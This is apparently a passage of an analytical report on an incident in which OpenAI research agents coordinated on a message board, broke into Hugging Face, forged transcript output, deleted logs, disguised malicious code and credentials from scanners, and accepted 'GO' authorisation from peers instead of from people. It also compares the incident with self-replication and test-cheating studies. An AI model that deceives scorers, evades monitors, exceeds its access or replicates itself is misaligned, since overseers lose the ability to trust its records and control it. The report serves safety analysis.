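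False theories spread as well. Agents' containers sometimes reset without warning, and agents tried to predict the resets because one might also reload their targets. They first blamed memory shortages, until too many counterexamples appeared. Then one agent claimed, from very little data, that resets followed a regular schedule. It told a team to prepare for the next one, which did not come when predicted, and others quickly rejected the theory. Agents later hurried their experiments because of another forecast, which was also wrong.

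The mistaken belief about the scorer did the most damage and was much harder to correct. An agent that submitted a calculated flag stopped running before it could learn the result or tell anyone, so agents that copied the belief from the board had no easy way to test it. Sharing information made the group better at hacking, but also led hundreds of agents to make the same mistake.

By July 13 the group had found no general way to fool the scorer it imagined. METR thinks agents reached some milestones that a single agent probably could not have, even with a long run, but it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson cites a result from the AI company Anthropic that agents working together find about as many software flaws as agents working separately with the same total number of tokens. Cooperation may help more with attacks than with finding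 flaws, because many agents can act before defenders respond and can combine flaws that no single agent would have connected.

### Whose permission counted

One agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents adopting one another's goals. The first agent had correctly seen that it needed permission, but it accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to give it.

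METR found no agent that turned to a person. Three to six considered it, less than half of one per cent of those METR studied. Some of them saw no way to do it, since a test agent has no user to talk to. A few agents reported problems to the message board. One found a private key in some logs and posted an urgent call for containment on the board, where only other agents would see it.

The lack of an obvious channel only partly excuses the agents' failure to report what was happening. They spent days looking for routes through networks that their developer had closed, and at least one could send email, yet METR found none that looked for a way to report. METR's search may have missed some cases, but it would have to have missed a great many to change this conclusion.

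### Three explanations

AI systems collude when they secretly work together against the people responsible for them. Some threat models assume that capable AIs will collude, and collusion would undermine safety plans in which one AI watches another. The incident's implications for these threat models and safety plans depend on why the agents cooperated.

The first explanation is that the agents applied what they had learned from approved teamwork more widely. OpenAI attributes the unofficial messaging to the agents' training in teamwork, and Anderson argues that such training can also teach agents to defer to one another. That would explain the GO case well, because an agent that has often waited for a go-ahead from a coordinating agent may respond to any message that looks like one. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive said the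 collusion was not so surprising because agent collaboration is an industry trend. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a shared message board.

If this explanation is right, agents can collude without a secret common goal, as long as they can communicate and are in the habit of treating one another as colleagues. An outsider who could post on a message board the agents use could exploit the same habit. An AI monitor with similar training might also accept an agent's assurance that somebody had approved its actions, so developers should not let the agents it watches give it instructions. But developers can do more about this cause than about the other possible ones. OpenAI is already building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

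A second explanation is that the agents cooperated because most of them were copies of one model. Game theorists illustrate the logic with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Against an unrelated player, defecting always scores higher. But if the players are so alike that they make the same choice with probability s, cooperating scores 3s on average and defecting scores s + 5(1 − s). Cooperating scores higher once s exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, and exact copies would easily pass that threshold.

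Experiments give this idea some support. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language-model agents typically defected in games of this kind, but they cooperated more when they were shown a higher score for how similar they were. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested four models in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. Telling a model that it was playing against itself significantly changed how much it cooperated, but the change could be an increase or a decrease. In the reasoning that METR quotes, the Hugging Face agents wrote about peers, fairness and the collective, but not about copies that would choose as they did. The board also included agents running two different models.

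Similarity could still matter without any such calculation. Agents with the same training may react alike to the same message, and METR suggests that shared training helped the agents understand posts that looked too terse to make sense. Anderson argues that many threat models overlook a danger here. If something in its surroundings leads one agent to misbehave, many others may do so at almost the same time, even if none of them has a lasting hidden goal. Evidence that a model isn't scheming would then not rule out a sudden change in how a large group behaves. Anderson concludes that a monitor should run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. This would help much less if the problem were teamwork training that every developer uses.

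The third and most alarming explanation is that the agents were more loyal to other AIs than to people. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists "peer altruism" among the findings its author had not expected. Agents helped peers even when this somewhat disadvantaged them, while hardly any considered warning a human. If they generally preferred AIs to people, the threat models that assume collusion would be right, and choosing a monitor from another model family might not help, because it could be loyal to AIs too.

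Loyalty between agents is the explanation that the incident supports least. An agent that told a person would have exposed its own cheating, so self-interest is enough to explain much of the silence. METR's analysis tagged only 21 of 100 attackers as wanting to help peers. Recruiters treated other agents as expendable, and the email veto protected a person from the group. *Liquid Intelligence* offers an alternative explanation but calls it unproven. Training rewards a model rather than each agent running on it, so agents may not learn to distinguish themselves clearly from others. An agent may then continue a peer's work as if it were its own. This would look like loyalty, but the agent might respond the same way to a message from anyone else.

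Teamwork training best fits the record, together with the fact that the agents on the board mostly faced the same problem and could share a solution. The evidence for the role of training is still indirect, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that lacked it. *Liquid Intelligence* reports weak evidence against that role from a contribution game, in which GPT-5.6 Sol behaved only slightly differently from a much older model, GPT-4.1 nano. But the game does not test whether an agent takes orders, and the author could not test the internal research model.

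Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents solvable tasks and a board full of requests for improper help, then varying what the agents believe about who is asking. If similarity matters, agents should help less when the requests come from another company's model. If they are loyal to AIs, they should help an unrelated AI but refuse a human who makes the same request. If teamwork training explains their cooperation, they should help anyone who sounds like a member of the team.

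### Can one AI watch another?

The agents' silence is weaker evidence about AI monitors than it may seem, because no agent on the board had the job of watching the others. OpenAI's auto-review model and METR's analysis agents did have that job, and both found a great deal of misconduct in records of the attack.

However, those reviews took place afterwards, when the attackers could not message the reviewer. A live monitor that shares a workspace with the agents it watches could receive the same appeals and false authorisations that influenced agents on the board. A monitor that reads one agent at a time could also miss harm done by a group, because, as Anderson notes, the group can split the harm into steps that each look harmless. Somebody therefore also has to watch the messages between agents.

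Training agents to ignore one another would be risky because an agent that resists every outside influence may also resist correction by people. Anderson points to Anthropic's attempt to make its Claude models more resistant to hostile agents. In a simulated business competition, Claude began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to the new training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed both kinds of training from a later model.

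## Did the agents deceive people or resist oversight?

People and AIs that monitor agents rely on records of what the agents did. In this incident, some agents falsified those records. Agents also evaded security software and gave malicious files harmless-looking descriptions. This behavior resembles scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a developer would reject, but the agents aimed most of the deception at a computer program.

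On July 22, a day after OpenAI accepted responsibility, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, saw no sign that the models had schemed or tried to mislead users. He thought they had stuck to the goal that OpenAI set them. METR had not yet read the agents' reasoning at that point. The transcripts later revealed far more deception than he had recognized, but they mostly support his view on scheming.

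### The automated scorer

The agents mainly targeted the scorer, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained their flags. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. This is probably an underestimate, because the AI model that searched the transcripts seems to have interpreted the question narrowly. Looser estimates, which also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

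At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries, where the record shows one command but the computer did something else. At least a dozen agents helped develop the technique for faking them, and nearly a hundred reproduced it. At first the agents could only add a false line to a command's real output, but by July 11 they could replace the output completely. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, including one where the output was just the word "SPOOFTEST".

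METR found no agent that used the technique to fake a whole solution, but this may have had little to do with restraint. An agent that had developed an early version told another that the technique could fake a captured flag, but advised against trying this until they had tested it more, on the grounds that a failed attempt would expose the other agent to the calculated flag and disqualify it. Many of the most active agents then stopped abruptly on July 12, probably before they could submit anything. METR did not look closely at how the remaining agents cheated when they submitted their answers.

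Agents that had already seen the calculated flag also tried to remove the evidence from their records. They edited or deleted the log files they could reach, although they usually recognised that the scorer would probably use a different copy. One considered whether this was ethical and whether it would be detected. METR found no successful changes to past entries up to July 13.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI itself supplied. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a log after the system stored it. But a log that accurately records false output still misleads its readers, and METR's investigators were reading these logs to find out what had happened.

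### Security checks

Agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI. When a scanner rejected files for containing a database credential, one agent planned to disguise the credential. Another found that Hugging Face was blocking the relays it had tried, and looked for others that might pass as home internet connections. Agents also considered faking the routine checks that OpenAI's systems use to confirm a machine is working.

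METR described this evasion as fairly "myopic", because agents dealt with a check only when it blocked their next step. It did not see more sophisticated attempts to hide evidence, but was not confident its search would have caught them. METR's examples come from the early set of about 285 transcripts, because it had little time to study the results from the full set.

A scheming agent would also try to avoid setting off alarms that did not block it, since any alarm could lead to an investigation. OpenAI's agents paid little attention to such alarms. In the weeks before the attack, their scanning set off an alert and their traffic crashed the package server.

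### People outside OpenAI

METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people. The clearest cases involved Hugging Face. The agent that proposed a malicious change to the company's private code labelled it "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of new code.) In its summary, METR called this representative of the most severe cases it found. Another agent described a malicious configuration file as a "standalone metadata test".

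When one agent requested access to a dataset, it used a stolen Hugging Face account that looked more established than others, because it thought the request would be more likely to succeed. Another agent considered keeping a method off the message board for a while, partly to avoid a "service patch". METR thinks the agent may have worried that other agents would alert people, who would then fix the flaw.

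METR found few of these cases partly because it searched for agents that wrote about fooling people, and an agent can mislead someone without writing about it. Anyone who reviewed a request from a stolen account, for example, would have believed it came from the account's owner, whatever the agent had been thinking. The agents probably deceived outsiders more often than METR's search suggests if deception is judged by the EU code's standard, which counts the false beliefs an agent produces.

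### OpenAI's staff

The evidence that agents tried to fool OpenAI's staff is even weaker. In every case METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts were aiming to trick the scorer. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Its researchers told METR that they were running monitors designed to detect severe deception and had found nothing notable, though that work was unfinished. Even the accounts that agents created on the package server in June were poorly disguised. One was called "karchive7dee-admin", which does not look like an employee's name.

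However, OpenAI's staff use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so an agent that fooled the scorer would also have misled the staff. It would have made the model look better at hacking than it was. This fits an agent that was only trying to pass the test better than one scheming for looser supervision, which would do better to hide its hacking ability.

In one deception, agents got the package server to store their own file under the name of a trusted CyberGym file. They wanted an easier target for their own task, but any other test that requested the trusted file could have received theirs instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any test had used the agents' file.

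*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* gives a much harsher reading, accusing the agents of covering up evidence and "enforcing a universal code of silence towards humans". The first charge is fair if it refers to the scorer. The second goes too far, because although the agents did keep silent, METR doesn't describe any agent stopping another from warning a person. One agent vetoed an email to a dataset's owner, but that email was a request for access rather than a warning.

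### Openness in the chains of thought

The agents falsified records of their actions but not their chains of thought. Ajeya Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that investigators could read an agent's plan to fake a command and then see a command that made no sense. OpenAI called the agents "highly explicit" about these attempts. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, but it found many that reasoned they should avoid looking at the calculated flag to keep their records clean.

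The agents were probably open in their reasoning because they did not expect the scorer to read it, so their openness is not evidence of honesty. One asked itself, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that the models may have learned to expect this in training, since OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, or picked it up from the ExploitGym paper.

An agent that expects nobody to score its reasoning has little reason to falsify it, so the chains of thought are better evidence of what the agents wanted. If many agents had been pursuing a secret plan against OpenAI, some would probably have written about it as freely as they wrote about cheating.

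Future models may be less open about their intentions in their chains of thought. ZME Science's *A new study reveals AI is hiding its true intent* describes earlier OpenAI research, which found that a model penalised for what it writes in its chain of thought can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought much more widely and to discourage misaligned behaviour more during training. If it based any penalties on the chains of thought, it could lose the kind of evidence that made it possible to understand this incident.

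### What the searches could have missed

METR may not have found everything. Its first search for deception missed the falsified commands, and it learned of them only on its third visit to OpenAI. The later search, which found the 96 transcripts, also missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. A model that had taken part in the attack did most of the searching. Agents might also have been able to alter records they could not reach before after July 13, which is outside the period METR studied.

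METR replies that falsification good enough to leave no traces would have been a big step beyond the crude tests it found. If agents had been working towards that, some less successful attempts should have been visible. METR also saw no message on the board announcing such a success, although it did not search thoroughly.

This reply is convincing for group projects, because agents shared their progress, but less so for a single agent that kept a discovery to itself. The agent that worried about a "service patch" considered doing this. To avoid detection, even that agent would have had to keep the plan out of its chain of thought, and METR found no sign that agents could or wanted to do so. Widespread hidden deception is therefore unlikely, but the searches cannot rule out isolated cases.

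None of METR's twelve searches of the full set of transcripts was for signs that the agents had long-term goals of their own. On its first visit, METR did look for motives other than finishing the task, but only in 10 to 30 transcripts.

### Shutdown, resets and lost access

Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an agent trying to stop people from shutting it down, even in OpenAI's account of the shutdowns between July 20 and July 25. This is weaker evidence that no agent resisted than it sounds, because METR's twelve searches did not cover shutdown resistance and the shutdowns fell outside the period METR studied.

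The agents that volunteered for risky experiments clearly had no strong drive to keep running. Others tried to trigger container resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent memory. After one reset, an agent found messages on the board that it had evidently written but could not remember.

The agents took more care to preserve their work than to keep their own runs going. They seem to have backed up their notes on the message board in case of a reset. Two agents agreed to watch the same modified target file and restore it if it disappeared, so that the project could continue if either agent crashed.

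When agents lost access, they mostly waited or told the other agents. After Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, one considered creating a new login for a software service, found that it could not, and decided to wait. Another reported to the board that a stolen key no longer worked. The first agent might well have restored its access if it could. But nobody was trying to switch it off, so this would have been an attempt to get back into someone else's system rather than to resist a shutdown.

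The agents' return to the internet on July 8 looks more like resistance, because OpenAI had rebuilt the package server to keep them out. But these agents were in new runs started after the rebuild, and there is no evidence that they knew they were undoing a repair. The administrator accounts that agents created are more worrying, because a lasting account makes intruders harder to remove, whatever its purpose. By July 19, agents could also issue themselves new administrator credentials, so deleting their accounts would not have been enough to lock them out.

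ndurner writes in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* that the models "stayed corrigible this time", meaning they remained open to correction by people. That claim is too strong, because nobody tried to correct them during the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that stopped together on July 12 apparently had no warning, so they had no chance to resist. ndurner also argues, more persuasively, that a less corrigible successor could hide behind the same kind of test-gaming. Staff used to seeing agents falsify records to pass a test might not notice one that did it for another reason.

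### Which predictions of scheming hold up?

The incident fits the prediction that agents will deceive. Agents falsified records that people rely on and gave false descriptions of malicious code. But reward-seeking agents would also be expected to do this, and reward-seeking better explains why the agents focused on the scorer and tried to exaggerate their abilities.

The available evidence goes against the prediction that agents will hide their real aims from their developer. The agents described their plans openly in their chains of thought, and the plans were mostly about the test. They also took conspicuous risks for a test score, and a skilled schemer should avoid such risks.

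The data are not enough to determine whether the agents would have resisted shutdown, or whether they would have behaved better if they had thought people were watching. The data also don't rule out that an agent that refused to join the attack or stayed off the message board was hiding its goals and waiting for a better opportunity.

Researchers could test shutdown resistance directly by telling agents partway through a similar task that staff were about to stop them, giving the agents a way to interfere, and recording whether they used it. Repeating the test with agents that had no unfinished task would help show whether any resistance served to keep the agents running or to get the task done.

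## How does the incident compare with tests of autonomous replication?

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because, as far as anyone has reported, their models ran only on its own hardware. If the agents had copied a model to other people's computers and kept it running there, OpenAI could not have stopped it by shutting down its own hardware. Researchers have tested AI systems for this ability since 2023, and their results help show how close the July agents came to it.

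### What the tests measure

An AI system has to do several things to replicate without human help. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, tracks four of them with a benchmark called RepliBench.

1. The system obtains the model's weights.
2. It obtains computing power, and usually money to pay for it, which may mean passing a bank's or a cloud company's identity checks.
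3. It copies the weights to the new computer and starts the model there.
4. It keeps its access to that computer over time.

Testing these parts separately is safer than asking a model to do the whole task, and it shows where an agent gets stuck. But good scores on the parts can make the whole task look easier than it is. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of success at each of the four parts, it would get through all of them only about 13% of the time.

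### Tests up to 2025

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests by ARC Evals, which became METR. The researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to use a phishing email to get the university login of a student who had agreed to be targeted. When a model refused, the researchers replaced its refusal with a statement that it would make a plan, because they wanted to measure ability, not willingness.

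The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested completed only the easiest tasks. One agent took more than a hundred steps on the phishing task, but it had researched a different person with the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but they would not rule it out for the next generation of models.

Their definition of replication covered making money, using it to get computing power, installing the model on new systems and switching strategies when one fails. It left out stealing the weights, because a leak or a human thief could put them within the AI's reach anyway. An agent could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to escape from its developer.

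In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported tests of self-copying alone. They used two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Agents running on the models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, produced a separate, working copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a later Fudan test reached 70% with a smaller model. In that test, the agent had direct access to the computer it was copying itself to, so it did not have to break in.

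RepliBench, from 2025, covers more of the replication process. On 11 of its 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified tasks that involved getting computing power and money, and were worse at copying themselves to a new machine and keeping access to it.

In one frequently quoted result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. That measure is generous, because a real intruder that fails nine times may alert somebody before it succeeds. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

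### Breaking in and copying in one test

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the newest detailed results in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a web server, find its login details and install a complete working model on it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay with the companies that made them. They instead copied one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which the researchers had put on the agent's machine.

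| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 in 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 in 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 in 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 in 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 in 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 in 36 | 33% |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that needs one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of the runs it did not refuse.

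The Claude models found it easier to break into the server than to get a copy of the weights working. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights across in only eight and got the copy working in two. Opus 4.5 also took control every time and usually copied the weights, but most of its copies failed to answer. Opus 4.6 did much better, mainly because it could finish the installation.

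Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

That demonstration proves such a chain is possible but gives no success rate. In more controlled tests, a larger Qwen model produced working copies in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If each copy had only one try and the results were independent, about one chain in a thousand would produce working copies on all three servers.

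The servers were also much easier to attack than most real targets. Each had a single simple flaw, no defences, hardware powerful enough to run the model, and login details stored where a real website would rarely keep them. The agents knew which server to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

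### Where the capability stands

The Palisade chain weakens but does not overturn the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months earlier, that AI systems could not yet combine the skills needed for loss of control. An agent combined several of those skills, but the chain was short and the targets were artificial.

*Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), a paper on detecting loss of control with public information, still stated that agents could not yet replicate fully autonomously using publicly available techniques. It cited the AI Security Institute's 2025 work for this claim, so it was not responding to the newer tests. This claim and the newer results can both be right if "fully" includes finding targets and surviving against defenders, which Air and colleagues did not test.

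An AI might also reproduce without copying its weights, by training a successor on its own output. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can in principle replicate and evolve, but that training a large one this way remains technically and economically infeasible. An agent running on a leading model therefore still needs the weights to make a true copy of itself.

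AI companies have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. These changes look badly timed, given how fast the success rates have risen.

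The best models can probably break into a poorly secured server and install a model whose files they already have. None of these tests shows a model stealing its own weights from its developer, finding a suitable machine by itself and continuing to run there while people try to remove it.

### The incident, part by part

The agents in the incident did some of what replication requires, and did it on real machines. METR's 2023 definition included adapting to failure, so the table also covers how agents passed on their work.

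| Part of replication | In the tests | In the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Palisade's researchers supplied them | Not described |
| Buying computing power | A relative strength on RepliBench, in simplified form | Not described |
| Finding and using credentials | Common against Palisade's easy servers | Shown, at Hugging Face and other services |
| Running code on others' machines | Common against the same servers | Shown, at Hugging Face and in the Modal container |
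| Copying and starting the model elsewhere | Up to 81% of runs | Not described |
| Keeping access | A relative weakness on RepliBench | Shown for several days, in the Modal container |
| Passing work to a successor | Copies in Palisade's chain forwarded their instructions | Shown, but OpenAI had launched the successor |

The agents took over computing power instead of buying it. Besides running code on Hugging Face's servers, they started new workloads in two of its clusters on July 12, according to OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent using these machines to run an AI model, and it is unclear whether the machines had suitable chips. Agents also tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI saw no attempt succeed.

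The agents' most durable outside base was the Modal container, which they controlled for about four days and built shared tools for so that other agents could use it. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a program that kept fetching new commands. Hugging Face's first notice, which Willison quotes, described control channels that moved by themselves and used public services. These are harder to remove than a single stolen account, because closing one channel may leave others open.

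This is nearly the reverse of the RepliBench results, where models were better at getting computing power and money than at keeping access. The difference may be partly because the internal research model was newer and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent. But the comparison is loose, since renting a server with a bank card and hijacking somebody else's are different skills.

OpenAI launched both the founding agent and its successor, so the handover between them was not replication, though it is the part of the incident that most resembles it. To replicate, an agent has to start its own successor on a machine that its developer does not control.

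### What the missing parts would have changed

The agents did not have the model weights, so everything they built outside OpenAI depended on OpenAI's computers. A program left on a Hugging Face server could fetch commands, but once OpenAI had stopped the models, no agent was left to write them. Each copy in Palisade's tests included a full model and ran it locally, so it would have kept running after the original was switched off.

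Even so, one escaped copy would not necessarily spread widely. If each copy can attack n suitable servers before defenders remove it, and each attack produces a working copy with probability p, then each copy leaves n × p new copies on average. The population grows only if n × p is more than one. That would take two servers per copy at Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, and 17 at Opus 4's rate of 6%.

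Defenders can reduce either number only after they notice the copies. A copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues contrast this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. OpenAI took longer than that to realise that its agents had escaped.

Moving a large model is conspicuous because of its size, but AI companies routinely make big transfers between servers, so a defender would have to distinguish the model's transfer from ordinary traffic. The larger Qwen model's weights were about 119 gigabytes, some 160 times the size of the private CyberGym file that the July agents downloaded. The weights of OpenAI's models may well be larger.

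An agent could also continue its project without stealing any weights by installing an open-weight model on a hijacked machine and giving it the notes. Some agents in Palisade's tests, on their own initiative, downloaded a model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from their own machine. In the incident, plans had already passed between agents running on different models. A substitute model would probably have been less capable than the internal research model, but OpenAI could not have switched the substitute off. Neither August report describes agents trying this.

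The missing parts matter less for a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where the weights and hardware are already in place. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this scenario. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, so they had got further towards a rogue deployment than towards replicating outside the company.

### Why they may not have tried

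Nobody has described the agents copying a model, but that does not show they were unable to. They were trying to pass an ExploitGym task, and a copy on someone else's server would hardly have helped. It might have continued the research after the original agent's budget ran out, but it could not have submitted the original's answer. The message board already gave the agents the main benefit of having copies, since hundreds of other agents were working on the same problem at OpenAI's expense.

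Models in laboratory tests have tried to copy weights mostly when the situation gave them a reason. Air and colleagues cite two examples. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster and put them under operational pressure, and over half tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test of this kind, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that an agent has deployed.

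The task itself can also give an agent a reason to copy a model. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a persona that believed safety training hinders capability and told it to prepare a training run. The agent copied a model's weights into its workspace so that it could train the copy on harmful data. By contrast, according to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though scores on the relevant skills have risen sharply.

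Nothing comparable pushed the July agents to copy themselves, so the lack of an attempt is weak evidence about whether they could. The Palisade results suggest that they could have. GPT-5.4 installed a model on an easy server in a third of the runs it did not refuse, and the models in the attack were newer and had broken into far harder systems.

OpenAI has not said whether the agents could at any point have reached the files containing their own weights and stolen them. After the incident, it locked down the internal research model's weights and announced that it was more broadly "further controlling access to model weights". These steps suggest that OpenAI thought the earlier protection was too weak, but they are not evidence that an agent came close to reaching the files.

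The absence of copying is somewhat more informative about the agents' goals. About 700 of them took part in an attack that gave them control of other people's machines, and some had days to use it. If these models had a strong general tendency to spread, signs of it would probably have appeared in the transcripts. A weaker tendency, or one that appears only when an agent expects its developer to replace it, could have gone unnoticed.

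### Do real targets make it a stronger test?

OpenAI's technical report concludes that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". On this view, the incident shows more than the laboratory tests did, because Hugging Face was a working company with security staff and systems, while Palisade's servers had no protection. The July agents also had to find their own targets and a way in. Nobody had told them to attack, whereas Palisade instructed its agent to break in and copy the model.

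This argument is mostly right about hacking. The agents discovered flaws that the software's owners did not know about and combined them with stolen credentials. But some of the targets were less hardened than OpenAI's phrase suggests. The Modal container accepted requests from anyone, and Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public.

The scale of the attack also makes it hard to compare with a laboratory success rate. Palisade measured how often one run succeeded, while in July hundreds of agents searched for a way in and shared whatever worked. If each of 700 agents had only a 1% chance of finding an opening, independently of the others, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one would find one. The group's success is therefore a poor guide to what one escaped agent could do alone.

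Hugging Face also had people defending its systems, unlike the servers in Palisade's test. They shut the agents out less than three days after the first break-in, much faster than the ten-day median for detection alone. The agents' persistence looks less impressive because they kept their access only until somebody found them.

The incident doesn't show whether the agents could copy a model and start it running, because nobody has described them attempting this on the real targets. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4 took over every server but got a copy working only twice. Newer models have closed much of the gap between taking over a server and running a working copy, so the July agents might well have managed it. The evidence for this comes from Palisade's artificial servers, and the break-in at Hugging Face, though difficult, adds little to it.

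## How does it compare with laboratory tests of agent misbehaviour?

Replication tests measure what agents can do, while other experiments measure how they behave when a task goes wrong or their goal conflicts with their developer's. In some of these experiments, researchers give a model a reason to work against the people in charge, such as news that those people are about to shut it down. In others, researchers give the model a task it can't complete honestly. Commentators have compared the July attack with both kinds of experiment, but the agents behaved much more like the models given tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

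### A small-scale parallel from 2024

OpenAI came across the closest early parallel by accident. The *o1 system card*, OpenAI's September 2024 document on the tests and risks of its new o1 models, describes a hacking exercise in which the o1-preview model had to break into a target and read a flag. A bug in the test system had stopped the target from starting. While looking for the target, the model found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the machine hosting the test, and it used that access to get the flag.

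OpenAI called this behaviour "benign" and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting. It also wrote that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gathered more access when its goal proved impossible. Both descriptions are fair. The test's security did not depend on the boundary the model crossed, and the model stayed inside OpenAI's test system. But the task was broken, and the model pursued the flag using access that nobody had meant to give it, much as the ExploitGym agents did two years later.

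The model was also weak at hacking. Versions of about the same ability solved 43% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 7% of professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's July test was "totally normal" and that the change is in the models' capability. Failures in a test can now affect real systems.

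In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had not seen this kind of reward hacking in the finished o1 on its cybersecurity tasks. Later tests found plenty of this behaviour.

### Cheating on tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat when a task is impossible. It used two existing sets of programming tasks, with the automatic tests changed to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might describe a function that should return 2, while the test passed only if the function returned 3. The models were told to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated.

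GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in real software projects when one test had a wrong answer, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles in which one test had a wrong answer. Some models rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tests and returned the results needed to pass. Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests they had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The ExploitGym agents got no such feedback, but some had days to look for a way around their task.

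Models also cheat in tests that aren't deliberately impossible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its ordinary hacking tests, in which it had not prompted any model to cheat, and reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model sometimes tried to. The review covered five models with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%, or about 67 runs. Models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software for answers. OpenAI's agents did all three in July.

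One AISI test went wrong in much the same way as OpenAI's. A misconfiguration had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

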